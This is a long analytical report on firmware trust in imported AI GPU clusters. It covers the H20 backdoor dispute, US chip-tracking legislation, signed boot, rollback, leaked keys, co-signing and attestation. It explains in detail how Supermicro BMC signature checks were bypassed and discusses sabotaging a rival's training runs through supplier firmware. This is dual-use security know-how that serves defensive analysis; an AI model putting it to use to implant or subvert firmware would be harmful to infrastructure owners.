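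The regulator published no findings. In August, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20, especially for government work, and an account linked to the state broadcaster called the chip unsafe and outdated. By the end of the month, news agencies were reporting that Nvidia had told component makers to stop work on it. In September, the regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop ordering another Nvidia chip made for China. These steps do not show that Beijing believed in the backdoor, since it also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. Geopolitechs also notes that doubts about the H20 had grown after US officials publicly described it as far from Nvidia's best.

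### Evidence that could have settled the H20 dispute

The regulator could have proved its case with one chip, its firmware and a test that others could repeat. Nvidia had no equally simple way to prove the opposite. It could have shown Chinese inspectors the source code for the GPU's control processors and let them match it to the signed images. The inspectors would also have needed to compare the circuits in a sample of chips with the design. Even if everything matched, the result would have covered only the firmware they inspected, because Nvidia could sign a different image later.

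Either side could have run a more modest test, in which inspectors operated a few hundred H20s for months on a network, recorded all the traffic, and watched for unexplained messages or shutdowns. This would have exposed a chip that regularly reported its position, but it would have missed a function that waits for a trigger.

Nvidia could disable its GPUs through a firmware update, without a secret circuit. The GSP firmware arrives with each new driver, and the GPU loads it at every start, so Nvidia could sign a release that refused to run under some condition. The same is possible with any device that accepts its supplier's updates. A reader commenting on *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (2025), a post on Bruce Schneier's security blog, asked how a remote shutdown could work when a GPU sits inside a computer and doesn't handle networking. The objection is fair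 for the chip alone, but a condition built into the firmware would not require a command from outside.

The regulator had a better case on tracking. In May 2025 Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who has designed chips, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into Nvidia's products. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. By December Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it was not a backdoor. Whether chips must prove their location is a policy decision, though, and Congress was already working on it.

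### What the Chip Security Act would require

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop smugglers from taking advanced AI chips to China. Foster had told Reuters that he wanted rules to track chips and to prevent unlicensed ones from starting. The second rule would in effect have required a kill switch. The provisions of the current bill quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) cover only tracking and tampering. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but reproduces the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026.

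Under that text, the Commerce Department would have one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with techniques feasible at the time. It could be software, firmware, hardware or periodic inspections at the customer's site. Commerce would decide which to require, so the bill could become law without leading to any change in GPU firmware.

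The strictest option is a ping, which a GPU would have to send to signal its location when it comes online, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). The bill also requires companies to report to the Commerce Department when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, or when there are signs of tampering. An owner who blocked the signal to protect a secret cluster might be hard to distinguish from a smuggler.

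In a second stage, Commerce would have two years to assess stronger mechanisms and up to two more to require them. If the bill becomes law this month, the basic rule is due by December 2027, but the stronger one might not arrive until the end of 2030. Rehman thinks this is far too slow, and objects that announced inspections give smugglers time to move things around. The second stage matters more to a state buying chips, because it could lead to mandatory features in the hardware or firmware of later generations.

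The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him in technical discussions that they could of course do the tracking, but had never put it in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible* (2026) relays his account from MIT Technology Review. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster is a sponsor of the bill and the only source for the conversation, but Nvidia's own product makes his account believable.

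Apart from the question of feasibility, the same association and the lobby group TechNet called the tracking requirements "burdensome" in an earlier letter. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a more serious worry, that foreign governments might distrust tracked chips and stop buying American ones. The US would then lose its technological lead, and the tracking system would cover fewer chips.

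### Fleet Intelligence and how it locates a chip

In 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring the health of large numbers of GPUs. Its software is open source, and it can also check the integrity of GPUs cryptographically, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

The software locates a chip using the GPU's confidential computing features and the travel time of messages. A server at a known place sends a challenge, and the chip signs an answer with a key that never leaves the chip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the answer but not speed it up, and another machine cannot sign the answer without the chip's key.

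The accuracy of location verification is limited because cables bend and equipment along the route adds delay. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that it is accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is enough to distinguish Malaysia from mainland China, but not always Singapore from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

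On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced an expansion of its export compliance programmes. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that non-US cloud companies that rent out GPUs, often called neoclouds, will have to use Fleet Intelligence, and that Commerce Department audits will use the service's records. The service covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, about as many as one very large cluster contains. Nvidia gave no starting date for the requirement.

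The announcement does not obviously apply to a state that owns its cluster, since such a state is not a neocloud. A state that rents capacity from a local provider would be affected, and the provider's machines would send data to a service run by Nvidia, which also signs their firmware. When Nvidia launched the service, it said that the software only reads data and that its GPUs contain no kill switch. An owner can check the first claim against the published source code, at least for the part that runs on the host, but cannot check the second in the same way because it concerns closed firmware.

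### The bill in December 2026

House and Senate leaders have agreed to add the Chip Security Act and two other export bills to the defence authorization, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). He gave it on 3 December, when he publicly supported the measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). By 4 December negotiators had not released the final text, which could still differ from the committee's version. China denounced the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

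*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on the day of Scott's approval, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the committee that people were smuggling computers with the company's chips into China. Scott also complained in his opening statement that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location tracking does not prevent this, because those chips are where their licences allow them to be. One of the companion bills addresses remote access. Foster plans a stricter bill for next year that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. Depending on how the government enforced it, this could revive the idea of blocking chips from starting.

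### Sabotage through a supplier as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, argue that a great power would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain decisive superiority. Because each side knows this, they argue, each has a reason to hold back. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. The means they list range from spying and covert interference with training runs to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, physical attacks on data centres. Separately, to keep chips from rogue actors, they recommend firmware features that would let a chip determine its location and stop working outside approved places.

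A supplier's update channel looks well suited to such sabotage. One signed firmware image could reach every GPU in a cluster without anyone breaking into the building, and a later image could undo the damage. Stopping a training run this way would kill nobody, so it might be less likely to start a war than a missile strike.

A hidden ability to switch off a rival's GPUs would be a poor deterrent, because a deterrent has to be known to the other side and this one works only while it is secret. If the US government revealed it, the rival would freeze its firmware, cut the cluster off from outside networks and look for other chips. If the government kept quiet, the rival would have nothing specific to fear. Crypto AG lasted for decades because its owners used it to listen, which left no visible damage, whereas stopping a national AI project would lead to an investigation within hours.

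An attacker could choose less visible tampering, such as a small slowdown or occasional errors that look like worn hardware. This might gain the attacker months, but it would not deter anyone, because a government that blames faulty power supplies would not recognize the problems as a warning from a rival.

The supplier would also lose a great deal. Nvidia earned 2.4 billion dollars from its less advanced chips in China last quarter, according to Faisal, but it would lose more in the rest of the world, because every government with Nvidia hardware would have seen proof that firmware signed by the company could contain an attack. The H20 lost much of its market on suspicion alone. A US government that expected a rival to reach superintelligence within weeks might accept that damage. In any lesser crisis, it would probably prefer a method that did not ruin one of the country's most valuable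 companies.

Critics also doubt the wider theory. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation replied in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025) that the nuclear analogy is misleading, because nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas this scheme calls for striking first, at a moment that is hard to identify. The forecaster Peter Wildeford added in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a state could not be confident of seeing how far a rival had got, or of stopping it for long. Hidden access through firmware would help a state see a rival's progress, since the access it needs to stop a training run also lets it watch the run. It would help less with stopping the rival for long, because the rival could resume from saved copies of the model on other machines.

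American export policy also weakens this lever against China, its most likely target. One bill in the defence package would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Smuggled Nvidia machines would still run Nvidia's firmware, but their operators have strong reasons to avoid its updates, and China's other clusters would run on chips whose firmware no American company signs. The states most exposed to an order from Washington are those that regard the United States as a friend, buy openly and install updates promptly.

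## Firmware signing and who holds the keys

The US government could affect a foreign cluster through an order to its chip supplier, because the supplier can sign firmware that the machines will accept, while the cluster's owner usually cannot. The same signature check stops most attackers from putting an implant in a node.

### How a signed boot works

1. The supplier computes a hash of the finished firmware image and signs the hash with its private key.
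2. During manufacture, the chip designer or board maker fixes the matching public key in the chip. Often it stores only a hash of the key, in fuses that nobody can reset.
3. When the power comes on, the root of trust starts from read-only memory and checks the first stage of the firmware.
4. If the check succeeds, the first stage starts and checks the second, and so on until the device is running.

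Let *m* be an image, *σ* its signature, *pk* the public key delivered with it and *H* the hash function. The chip holds *h₀*, the hash of the right public key, and *v*ₘᵢₙ, the lowest version number it accepts. It runs the image only if all of these are true:

*H*(*pk*) = *h₀*

Verify(*pk*, *H*(*m*), *σ*) = true

version(*m*) ≥ *v*ₘᵢₙ

The first line stops an attacker from signing an image with their own key and supplying that key. The second fails if even one bit of the image has changed since the supplier signed it. The third blocks old versions.

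The chain of signature checks has to begin in hardware, but on HPE's iLO4 it did not. Devices should also check an image both before installing it and at each start, because an intruder may be able to write to the flash chip without using the update process. Some devices also record a hash of each stage for the owner to inspect later, but this does not by itself stop a modified image from running.

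### Rollback and recovery

An old firmware image keeps its valid signature even after researchers find a vulnerability in it. Without a version check, an intruder could reinstall that image, as iLO4 allowed. MITRE, an American research organisation, lists this in its catalogue of threats to devices as something attackers have done. The entry, *Firmware Update Rollbacks Allowed*, gives the example of BlackTech, a group that has carried out firmware downgrade attacks.

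The device therefore has to store the minimum version where an intruder cannot lower it. Choosing when to raise it is harder. If the device raises it immediately after an update, attackers cannot reinstall the old version, but an owner whose new firmware turns out to be faulty cannot either. MITRE describes an alternative in which the device raises the minimum only after the owner's management service sends a secure message confirming that the new version works. The supplier can get around either design by repackaging old firmware under a new version number.

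Rollback protection could be a serious drawback for a state that audits firmware. If its operators install a newer version to fix an urgent bug, the nodes might never again accept the only version the state has examined.

The main public guidance on this is SP 800-193, *Platform Firmware Resiliency Guidelines*, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released in May 2018. The 2017 draft covers BMCs, GPUs, network adapters, power supplies and fans, and groups its requirements under protection, detection and recovery. A protected device accepts only authenticated updates, except for local updates made by someone physically present at the machine. Detection means finding altered firmware before it runs. Recovery requires access to an authentic firmware image, and an attack that damages the running firmware must not also prevent recovery.

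According to the draft, some owners will want automatic recovery because it is faster after a mass attack. A large cluster, with 99,000 BMCs, would be hard to recover manually. But an administrator may have specified in advance which version to restore, and that could be the version the attacker exploited. The machine would then go through repeated attacks and recoveries. Recovery can also overwrite the tampered image, so NIST asks manufacturers to preserve a copy where practical. That copy would be valuable evidence for a state investigating sabotage.

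### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that somebody with the private key approved exactly these bytes, not that the bytes are harmless.

CERT/CC (2026) reported that GIGABYTE had signed a firmware update tool, and shipped it with its updates, that users could use to bypass Secure Boot. The company said it would remove the tool from its packages. However, copies people already have still carry GIGABYTE's signature and will pass the check on any machine that accepts the key, unless someone revokes them.

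### The Supermicro bypasses

The check can also accept an image that nobody signed, even when the cryptography is sound. Supermicro's BMC updates are the best-documented example. *Broken Trust* (Ivanov, 2025), an analysis for the firmware security company Binarly, divides the update check into three steps.

First, the BMC takes the public key from the firmware it is already running and the signature from the uploaded image. Next, it reads the image's table of regions and computes one hash over all the regions that count as signed. Finally, it uses the public key to check the signature against that hash. The signatures usually use RSA with 4,096-bit keys and the hash is usually SHA-512, both of which are strong.

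The error is in the second step. The BMC had no list of its own showing which parts of the image to check, so the image determined what the BMC checked. A forged image could include the genuine signed content for the BMC to hash and different code for it to run. The hash would match and the signature would be valid, so the BMC would install code that Supermicro had never approved.

In the notation above, the device should compute *H*(*S*(*m*)), where *S* is a rule, fixed in the device, that selects the bytes that will run. Supermicro's firmware instead took *S* from *m*. Any format in which an image describes its own contents is prone to this mistake, and a supplier can avoid it only by fixing the selection in the device or by ensuring that the signature covers the description the device reads.

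Nvidia's offensive security team found the original flaw, and Supermicro published a fix in January 2025. An attacker needed administrator access to the BMC to exploit the flaw. That requirement is an obstacle, but many of the login flaws that researchers have found in BMCs provide this access. The signature check is supposed to stop an intruder with a stolen login from gaining permanent access to the server.

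Binarly examined the fix and got past it. It then got past the next one too.

| Published | Flaw | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | CVE-2024-10237 | The BMC trusted the table in the uploaded image |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-7937 | The fix restricted what the table could list, but the BMC still accepted a substitute table |
| September 2025 | CVE-2025-6198 | Boards with another table format had much the same error as in the first flaw |
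| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12006 | The next fix checked where the table was, not whether the signature covered it, and dropped the earlier restrictions |
| January 2026 | CVE-2025-12007 | The fix for the other format did not ensure that the signature covered the whole table |

CVE-2025-6198 is the most worrying of these for a buyer, because it also bypassed a hardware root of trust. Ivanov tested the X13SEM-F, a newer board whose documentation advertises this feature, and got its BMC to start with an altered kernel. The root of trust had checked only the bootloader, and nothing checked the kernel at start-up. Binarly had previously reported that the board used test keys for part of its start-up check. Supermicro had replied that additional logic authenticated the image with production keys, but the new flaw was in that logic.

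Ivanov could also return the board to an older firmware version. Supermicro lists anti-rollback among the security features of its recent server families, though it adds that some products lack certain features.

Binarly reported the second bypass for this board on 16 October 2025 (*Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass*, 2026), and Supermicro disclosed it three months later. Ivanov's *Have you patched?* (2026) reviewed the January 2026 firmware and concluded that it fixes the vulnerability. On boards with the first table format, the BMC now makes sure that the table it reads is the one the signature covers, and on the others it no longer lets the table rearrange the image. The repair took more than a year and three rounds of releases.

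Ivanov still had two reservations. First, Supermicro kept the same signing keys, so the signatures on the vulnerable old images remain valid, and the BMC now rejects those images only because their layout breaks the new rules. The second reservation applies only to the X13SEM-F. Its check used to run in a protected environment separate from the BMC's main operating system, but Supermicro put the new part of the check in the main operating system, where an intruder with full control of the BMC could potentially bypass it.

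Supermicro's *Vulnerability Disclosure* of January 2026 lists well over a hundred models with one of the two latest flaws. The H13DSG-OM, a board for AMD's MI300X data-centre AI GPU, appears both there and in the disclosure of September 2025. The owner of a cluster built on that board would have had to update every BMC at least twice within months to stay protected. Some models also need a transitional firmware version before they can take the final fix. Supermicro knew of no malicious use of any of the four flaws.

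In 2025 Supermicro relayed a warning that Google had found a weakness in the algorithm AMD processors use to verify microcode, the low-level code that controls how they carry out instructions. An administrator could use the weakness to load microcode that AMD had never approved and break the protection of an encrypted virtual machine. A state therefore cannot rely on the words "signed firmware only" on a specification sheet, and has to ask who has tested the signature check and what they found.

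### Leaked keys

Signature checks can't protect against an attacker who has the supplier's private key. In February 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia and leaked two of its code-signing certificates with their private keys. Both certificates had expired, but Windows still accepted some drivers signed with them, and within days other people were using them to sign malware. The leaked keys were for Windows software, and there is no public evidence that the keys for Nvidia's GPU firmware leaked.

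The next year a ransomware gang broke into MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, and began publishing the stolen data. According to Help Net Security's *MSI’s firmware, Intel Boot Guard private keys leaked*, Binarly found firmware signing keys for 57 MSI products and, for 116 products, keys for Intel Boot Guard, which checks a machine's first start-up code. Cybersecurity Help's *Intel BootGuard private keys leaked on dark web following MSI cyber heist* reported that the leak was also said to affect devices from Intel, Lenovo and Supermicro. Binarly (2023) also described a leaked key that could unlock debugging on some Intel chips, but thought it might be left over from pre-production.

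PKfail, a Secure Boot vulnerability that Binarly disclosed in 2024, resulted from carelessness. Secure Boot depends on a platform key, whose holder decides which other keys the machine trusts. AMI gave device makers test keys as examples, and Binarly found that hundreds of products had been sold with those keys still in place. The private half of one key had been publicly available on GitHub, in a file protected by a four-character password. *Compromising the Secure Boot Process* (Schneier, 2024) reports that hardly anyone noticed the leak until Binarly found it in January 2023 while investigating something else.

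Binarly's first list had almost 900 devices and 22 untrusted keys, in firmware released between 2012 and 2024, according to TechRadar's *Secure Boot has a major security issue*. Binarly then let the public upload firmware for testing. TechSpot reported that 791 of just over 10,000 images, or about 8 percent, contained an untrusted key. People chose what to upload, so the share among all machines could be quite different. Supermicro confirmed that some of its products had the test keys, and it issued fixes.

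### Revoking a key on installed machines

A supplier can recover from a leaked key only if the affected devices can be updated to reject it. PKfail could be fixed because a machine keeps its platform key in rewritable memory. Owners could install new firmware from the manufacturer or, as CERT/CC advised, use a tool from Microsoft and its partners to replace the test key themselves.

The manufacturer permanently burns a hash that identifies the Boot Guard key into the machine's hardware, so the key can't be replaced later. A machine whose Boot Guard key leaked in 2023 will accept start-up code signed with that key for as long as it is in use. MSI can use a new key for new models, but not for the ones it has already sold.

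NIST's draft notes that a rewritable key store lets a supplier recover from a leaked key but may be easier to tamper with. It encourages makers of fixed stores to plan for leaks. One way is to fix several public keys in the chip at the factory, each with its own fuse for revoking it. The supplier signs firmware with the private key that matches the first public key and keeps the others in reserve.

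Revoking a leaked signing key also invalidates every genuine image signed with it, so a cluster has to move to newly signed firmware before the revocation, and a node that misses this step might not start. In a cluster cut off from the internet, devices will go on accepting the leaked key until the operators carry in the revocation and apply it to each device.

An expiry date does not reliably stop a certificate from being accepted. Windows accepted Nvidia's expired certificates, and a device that is starting up often has no trustworthy clock to check the date against. Microsoft's 2011 Secure Boot certificates expired in June 2026. According to Supermicro, machines that rely only on those certificates stop getting security updates for their boot components.

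### The lock also stops the owner

The private keys for the firmware in an imported node normally stay with its suppliers, so the BMC would reject a fix to its code written by the state's engineers, as well as any open firmware the state had compiled itself.

The owner also depends on the supplier's willingness to keep signing updates. When CERT/CC reported the GIGABYTE tool, AMD replied that the product had passed the end of its security support and declined to give the flaw a CVE number. That was an ordinary commercial decision, but a government could have the same effect by forbidding a supplier to send updates to a particular country, leaving known flaws in nodes there unfixed.

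Turning off signature enforcement would be worse for most owners. A device without it, like the older boards in the PMFault experiments, would accept firmware from an intruder who has the same access as the state's engineers.

On most servers, owners can already install their own platform key for Secure Boot, as the PKfail repair tool shows, and so decide which operating systems may start. This has no effect on the firmware of the BMC, the GPUs or the network adapters.

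A large buyer may also be able to choose the key before the fuses are burned. Intel responded to the MSI leak by pointing out that system manufacturers generate the Boot Guard keys. A state that ordered enough custom boards could therefore ask the manufacturer to burn the state's own key into them. The state would then have to sign every start-up firmware update for those boards, including urgent ones, for as long as they were in service.

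### Co-signing and taking over the keys

Two open designs for a root of trust would give owners a formal role in firmware signing. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia announced Caliptra in 2022 as a block that chip designers can build into processors, GPUs and other chips. The supplier signs Caliptra's firmware, and the chip can also require the owner's signature. OpenTitan, which Google and the British non-profit lowRISC launched in 2019, is a design for a complete security chip. The chip's creator signs the first stages of the boot firmware, and the owner controls the later stages with its own key. An owner who sells the machine can transfer this control to the buyer.

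The two give an owner quite different powers.

| Whose signature the device requires | Can the supplier's image run without the owner's approval? | Can the owner's image run without the supplier's approval? |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's | Yes | No |
| Both (Caliptra with an owner key enforced) | No | No |
| The owner's, after the first stages (OpenTitan) | No, except in the first stages | Yes, except in the first stages |

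Co-signing would let a state veto firmware updates. This would protect it against a hostile update that a supplier signed under government orders, provided the state withheld its signature long enough to learn that something was wrong. For example, it could wait a month to see whether the release caused trouble elsewhere. But co-signing would not remove a backdoor from firmware already installed or let the state make its own repairs.

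If the state controlled the later stages, it could repair them, but its key would be more dangerous if stolen. A thief with a co-signing key would still need the supplier's signature, whereas a thief with an OpenTitan owner's key could sign working firmware alone. A state that lost its own key and had no backup might be unable to update thousands of nodes. Governments that already run certificate authorities for passports have the necessary expertise, but they would have to make it available to a data centre at short notice.

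Neither design has yet given ordinary buyers much control over AI servers. Nvidia helped found Caliptra, but it signs the firmware for its GB200 and GB300 racks itself, including the firmware for the external roots of trust. Supermicro's feature list for its recent families includes signed firmware, anti-rollback and automatic recovery, but no option for a customer's firmware key. As of December 2026, no major manufacturer appears to sell a complete AI node in which the customer must co-sign the BMC, GPU and adapter firmware. Even a chip that includes Caliptra would not guarantee customer co-signing, because the server manufacturer decides whether to enforce an owner's signature and whose key counts as the owner's.

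The companies that hold such keys design their own servers. Google, for example, has for years used its own security chip, Titan, to check the start-up firmware in its data centres. A state with a few thousand nodes cannot easily do the same, but several manufacturers compete to supply the BMC and the host's start-up firmware, so it could require co-signing in its tender for them. It has far less leverage over the GPUs, whose firmware only Nvidia can sign.

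## Checking which firmware each node is running

A state that cannot sign its nodes' firmware can still find out which firmware images they have loaded. It can use attestation, in which each device reports its own firmware. Attestation is automatic and can cover every node, but it relies on the supplier's hardware and keys. The state can also send technicians to read the memory chips, which is slow but depends much less on the supplier.

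### How attestation works

The version number on a login page is weak evidence of which firmware a node is running, because an implant can display a false one, as iLOBleed did. With attestation, the report comes from a component that the firmware being checked should not be able to change.

1. As the device starts, its root of trust computes a hash of each firmware image and stores the hashes where later code cannot alter them.
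2. A program called the verifier sends the device a fresh random number, the challenge.
3. The device signs the hashes and the challenge together, using a private key that never leaves it.
4. The verifier checks the signature, then follows a chain of certificates from the device's key up to the manufacturer's root certificate.
5. The verifier compares each hash with the reference measurement for that image.

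The verifier sends the device a new number as a challenge, and the device returns a report of its firmware hashes with a signature covering both the hashes and the number. The verifier accepts the report only if the signature is valid, the number is the one it just sent, and every hash matches its reference measurement. Without the challenge, an intruder could record a clean report, alter the firmware and keep presenting the old report.

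Most devices in an AI cluster exchange these messages using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry association DMTF. The latest version is 1.4.0 (DMTF, *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification*, 2025), while Nvidia's adapters and switch trays use 1.1. A challenge first establishes the device's identity, and a second exchange retrieves the measurements (Linux Plumbers Conference slides, 2022).

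The Internet Engineering Task Force's *RFC 9334* defines the roles in attestation. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* uses the same terms and states that Nvidia fills two of the roles for its networking products.

| Role | Task | Who does it in an Nvidia cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The GPU, adapter or external root of trust |
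| Verifier | Judges the evidence against a set of rules | Nvidia's cloud service, or software the owner runs |
| Relying party | Decides whether to trust the device | The owner |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device's key is genuine | Nvidia |
| Reference value provider | Publishes the approved hashes | Nvidia |

The owner also needs an inventory of devices. In a design from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs, the platform determines which devices are present before it collects any measurements. Otherwise, a device that sent no measurements could not fail a check.

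### One Nvidia GPU, from its fuses to a result

Gu and colleagues followed the attestation process on an H100. Nvidia burns a unique identity key into each GPU's fuses during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines a secret stored in its fuses with measurements of its early firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, which it uses to sign its reports. A verifier then checks those reports.

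1. The verifier collects five certificates. The GPU supplies the ones for its attestation key and identity key, and the driver supplies the three that connect them to Nvidia's root. The verifier replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver has supplied a false one.
2. It checks the signatures along the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
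3. It requests the report, which has 64 measurement records and identifies the versions of the driver and the GPU's start-up firmware (VBIOS).
4. It fetches the reference files for those versions from another Nvidia server and checks Nvidia's signature on them.
5. It compares the measurements. A single mismatch fails the GPU. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU begin confidential work.

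Nvidia generates the reference files when it builds each driver and VBIOS. According to Nvidia, the files cover the GPU's hardware configuration, its VBIOS, its state during start-up and operation, and the microcode that the driver loads.

Most customers can leave the comparison to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service, which runs in the cloud and returns a signed token for other software to check. Nvidia collects the customer's IP address and the GPU's unique identity to provide the service, so a state that used it for a secret cluster would reveal to Nvidia which GPUs were in use and which network address they connected from.

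Attestation can also block work on a GPU that fails the check. On Blackwell systems in confidential computing mode, the GPU releases the keys for its encrypted traffic only after the attestation chain passes (*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, 2026).

Nvidia can revoke a GPU's certificate, and its *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends that a user whose GPU fails the revocation check stop using the device or software and obtain a replacement. Revocation does not itself disable the chip, but if a cluster automatically blocks every GPU with a revoked certificate, Nvidia, or a government with power over Nvidia, could shut down the cluster's nodes by revoking certificates in bulk. An owner can avoid this by having a person review revocations before the cluster acts on them.

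### Verifying without a connection to Nvidia

An owner can largely verify firmware offline, using data from Nvidia. Of the three arrangements compared in Nvidia's *Integration Options*, one has Nvidia's cloud service do the verification. Another has the owner's machine do it, and Nvidia promises "zero network dependencies after setup". But Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* shows the local program still using Nvidia's servers for reference files and revocation status, so the promise probably holds only if the owner keeps copies of that data. According to Intel, its own attestation service can also verify Nvidia GPUs locally but gets the reference and revocation data from Nvidia.

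The third arrangement, Trust Outpost, runs on the owner's premises and stores both kinds of data there. Nvidia recommends it for clusters cut off from outside networks. Access requires an agreement with Nvidia, according to the company's *Customer-Managed Attestation*.

Reference files are ordinary signed files, so they are easy to carry in. An April 2025 page on the IETF's wiki shows how to download them from Nvidia's public server, which then had files for GPU drivers, VBIOS versions, switches and the ConnectX-7 adapter. The certificate for the ConnectX-7 files is valid until the end of 2039. Nvidia provides a set of reference files with each update package for the GB200 switch tray, and an owner can extract the hashes with a standard tool.

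Revocation is harder to handle offline. A disconnected cluster can check certificates only against those Nvidia had revoked by the last import, so it would keep accepting a device whose key had leaked since then. An attacker would still have to get a device with that key, or a machine imitating one, into the cluster.

Nvidia has also been tightening access to its servers. It announced that it would require account keys from 15 August 2025 and slow down requests without them. In March 2026 Nvidia's *Deployment Guide* still called the keys optional, but said that all production deployments would need them in future. Nvidia's terms forbid using the free research version in production. A state should therefore store the reference files for every firmware version it runs while it still can.

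### Parts of a node that report nothing

Attestation covers the main processors and controllers of a GB200 rack well, but it doesn't cover some of the smaller chips. The table combines Nvidia's documentation for the switch tray, adapters and DPU with its release notes for the rack.

| Component | Can the owner check it by attestation? |
|---|---|
| GPU | Yes |
| Compute tray's two management controllers | Yes, through external roots of trust |
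| Switch tray's BMC, FPGA, start-up firmware and two switch chips | Yes, through external roots of trust |
| Switch tray's operating system, NVOS | Partly: its bootloaders and some start-up settings |
| ConnectX-7 adapter | Yes, on secure models with production certificates |
| BlueField-3 DPU | Yes, with one report for its processors and adapter and another for its BMC |
| Switch tray's CPLDs | No |
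| Power shelves | Nvidia lists no reference file |

Nvidia's inventory of the switch tray's firmware includes a CPLD, a logic chip for power and control signals, but its list of components that can attest omits it. A tampered CPLD might be able to switch off a tray or keep a component from starting. The list also omits voltage regulators, which PMFault used to destroy processors.

According to Nvidia's *eRoT Measurements*, the external roots of trust report hashes of both stored copies of a component's firmware, of the root of trust's own firmware, and of the fuses that block old versions and revoked keys. An owner can also see whether anyone has ever installed a debug token, which permits unlocking the chip for testing. After an update, the spare copy takes a few minutes to match the active one, so a verifier that checks too soon would report mismatches on healthy trays.

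Some measurements have no published reference because they differ between devices. Nvidia's *Networking Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists six of these for the BlueField-3, covering its rollback counters and security configuration. An owner can record them when the card arrives and investigate any later change that an update does not explain.

In the switch tray, the BMC collects the other components' reports and passes them on. A compromised BMC could withhold a report, but it could not forge the components' signatures. According to Nvidia, if the person requesting a report through the switch's management interface leaves out the challenge, the BMC generates one. The owner should always supply the challenge, because otherwise a compromised BMC might be able to pass off an old report as new.

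Servers outside the GPU racks may report much less. For example, a storage server managed by HPE's iLO4 has no hardware root of trust that could verify its firmware.

### What a correct report establishes

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's confidential computing system, states that "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Somebody has to audit an image to learn what it does. If a supplier built a backdoor into an approved image, the image's hash would still be correct. Attestation would also miss accidental flaws, so a server with AMI's flawed MegaRAC firmware would have matched its reference measurements throughout the months before the patch.

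The hashes are also taken only when the firmware loads. If an intruder later exploits a memory error in a running BMC, the stored image and its hash stay the same. The check would have missed the code that Moore hid in a backup of a BMC's settings, too.

Relying on a correct report also means trusting the manufacturer's records and hardware. According to the same introduction, a user of AMD's system has to trust that AMD put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys secure, distributes authentic certificates, and left no exploitable flaw in its security processor's firmware. An Nvidia customer has to assume much the same about Nvidia. Anyone who controlled Nvidia's certificate authority could issue a valid identity to a device that reported whatever hashes its maker wanted.

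Owners have little room to replace Nvidia's certificate authority with their own. Nvidia gives every external root of trust in the switch tray a certificate that chains to Nvidia's root, and does not support other certificates (Nvidia, 2026). However, Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* says that BlueField-3 customers can add their own certificate chains. That would let a state confirm that a card is one it has registered, but the measurements would still come from Nvidia's hardware and firmware. Attestation is therefore good evidence that a thief or shipper has not tampered with a device, but almost no evidence that Nvidia has not.

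### Attacks on attestation

Researchers have recently forged attestation reports for server processors in two ways, one that requires access to the machine and one that uses only software.

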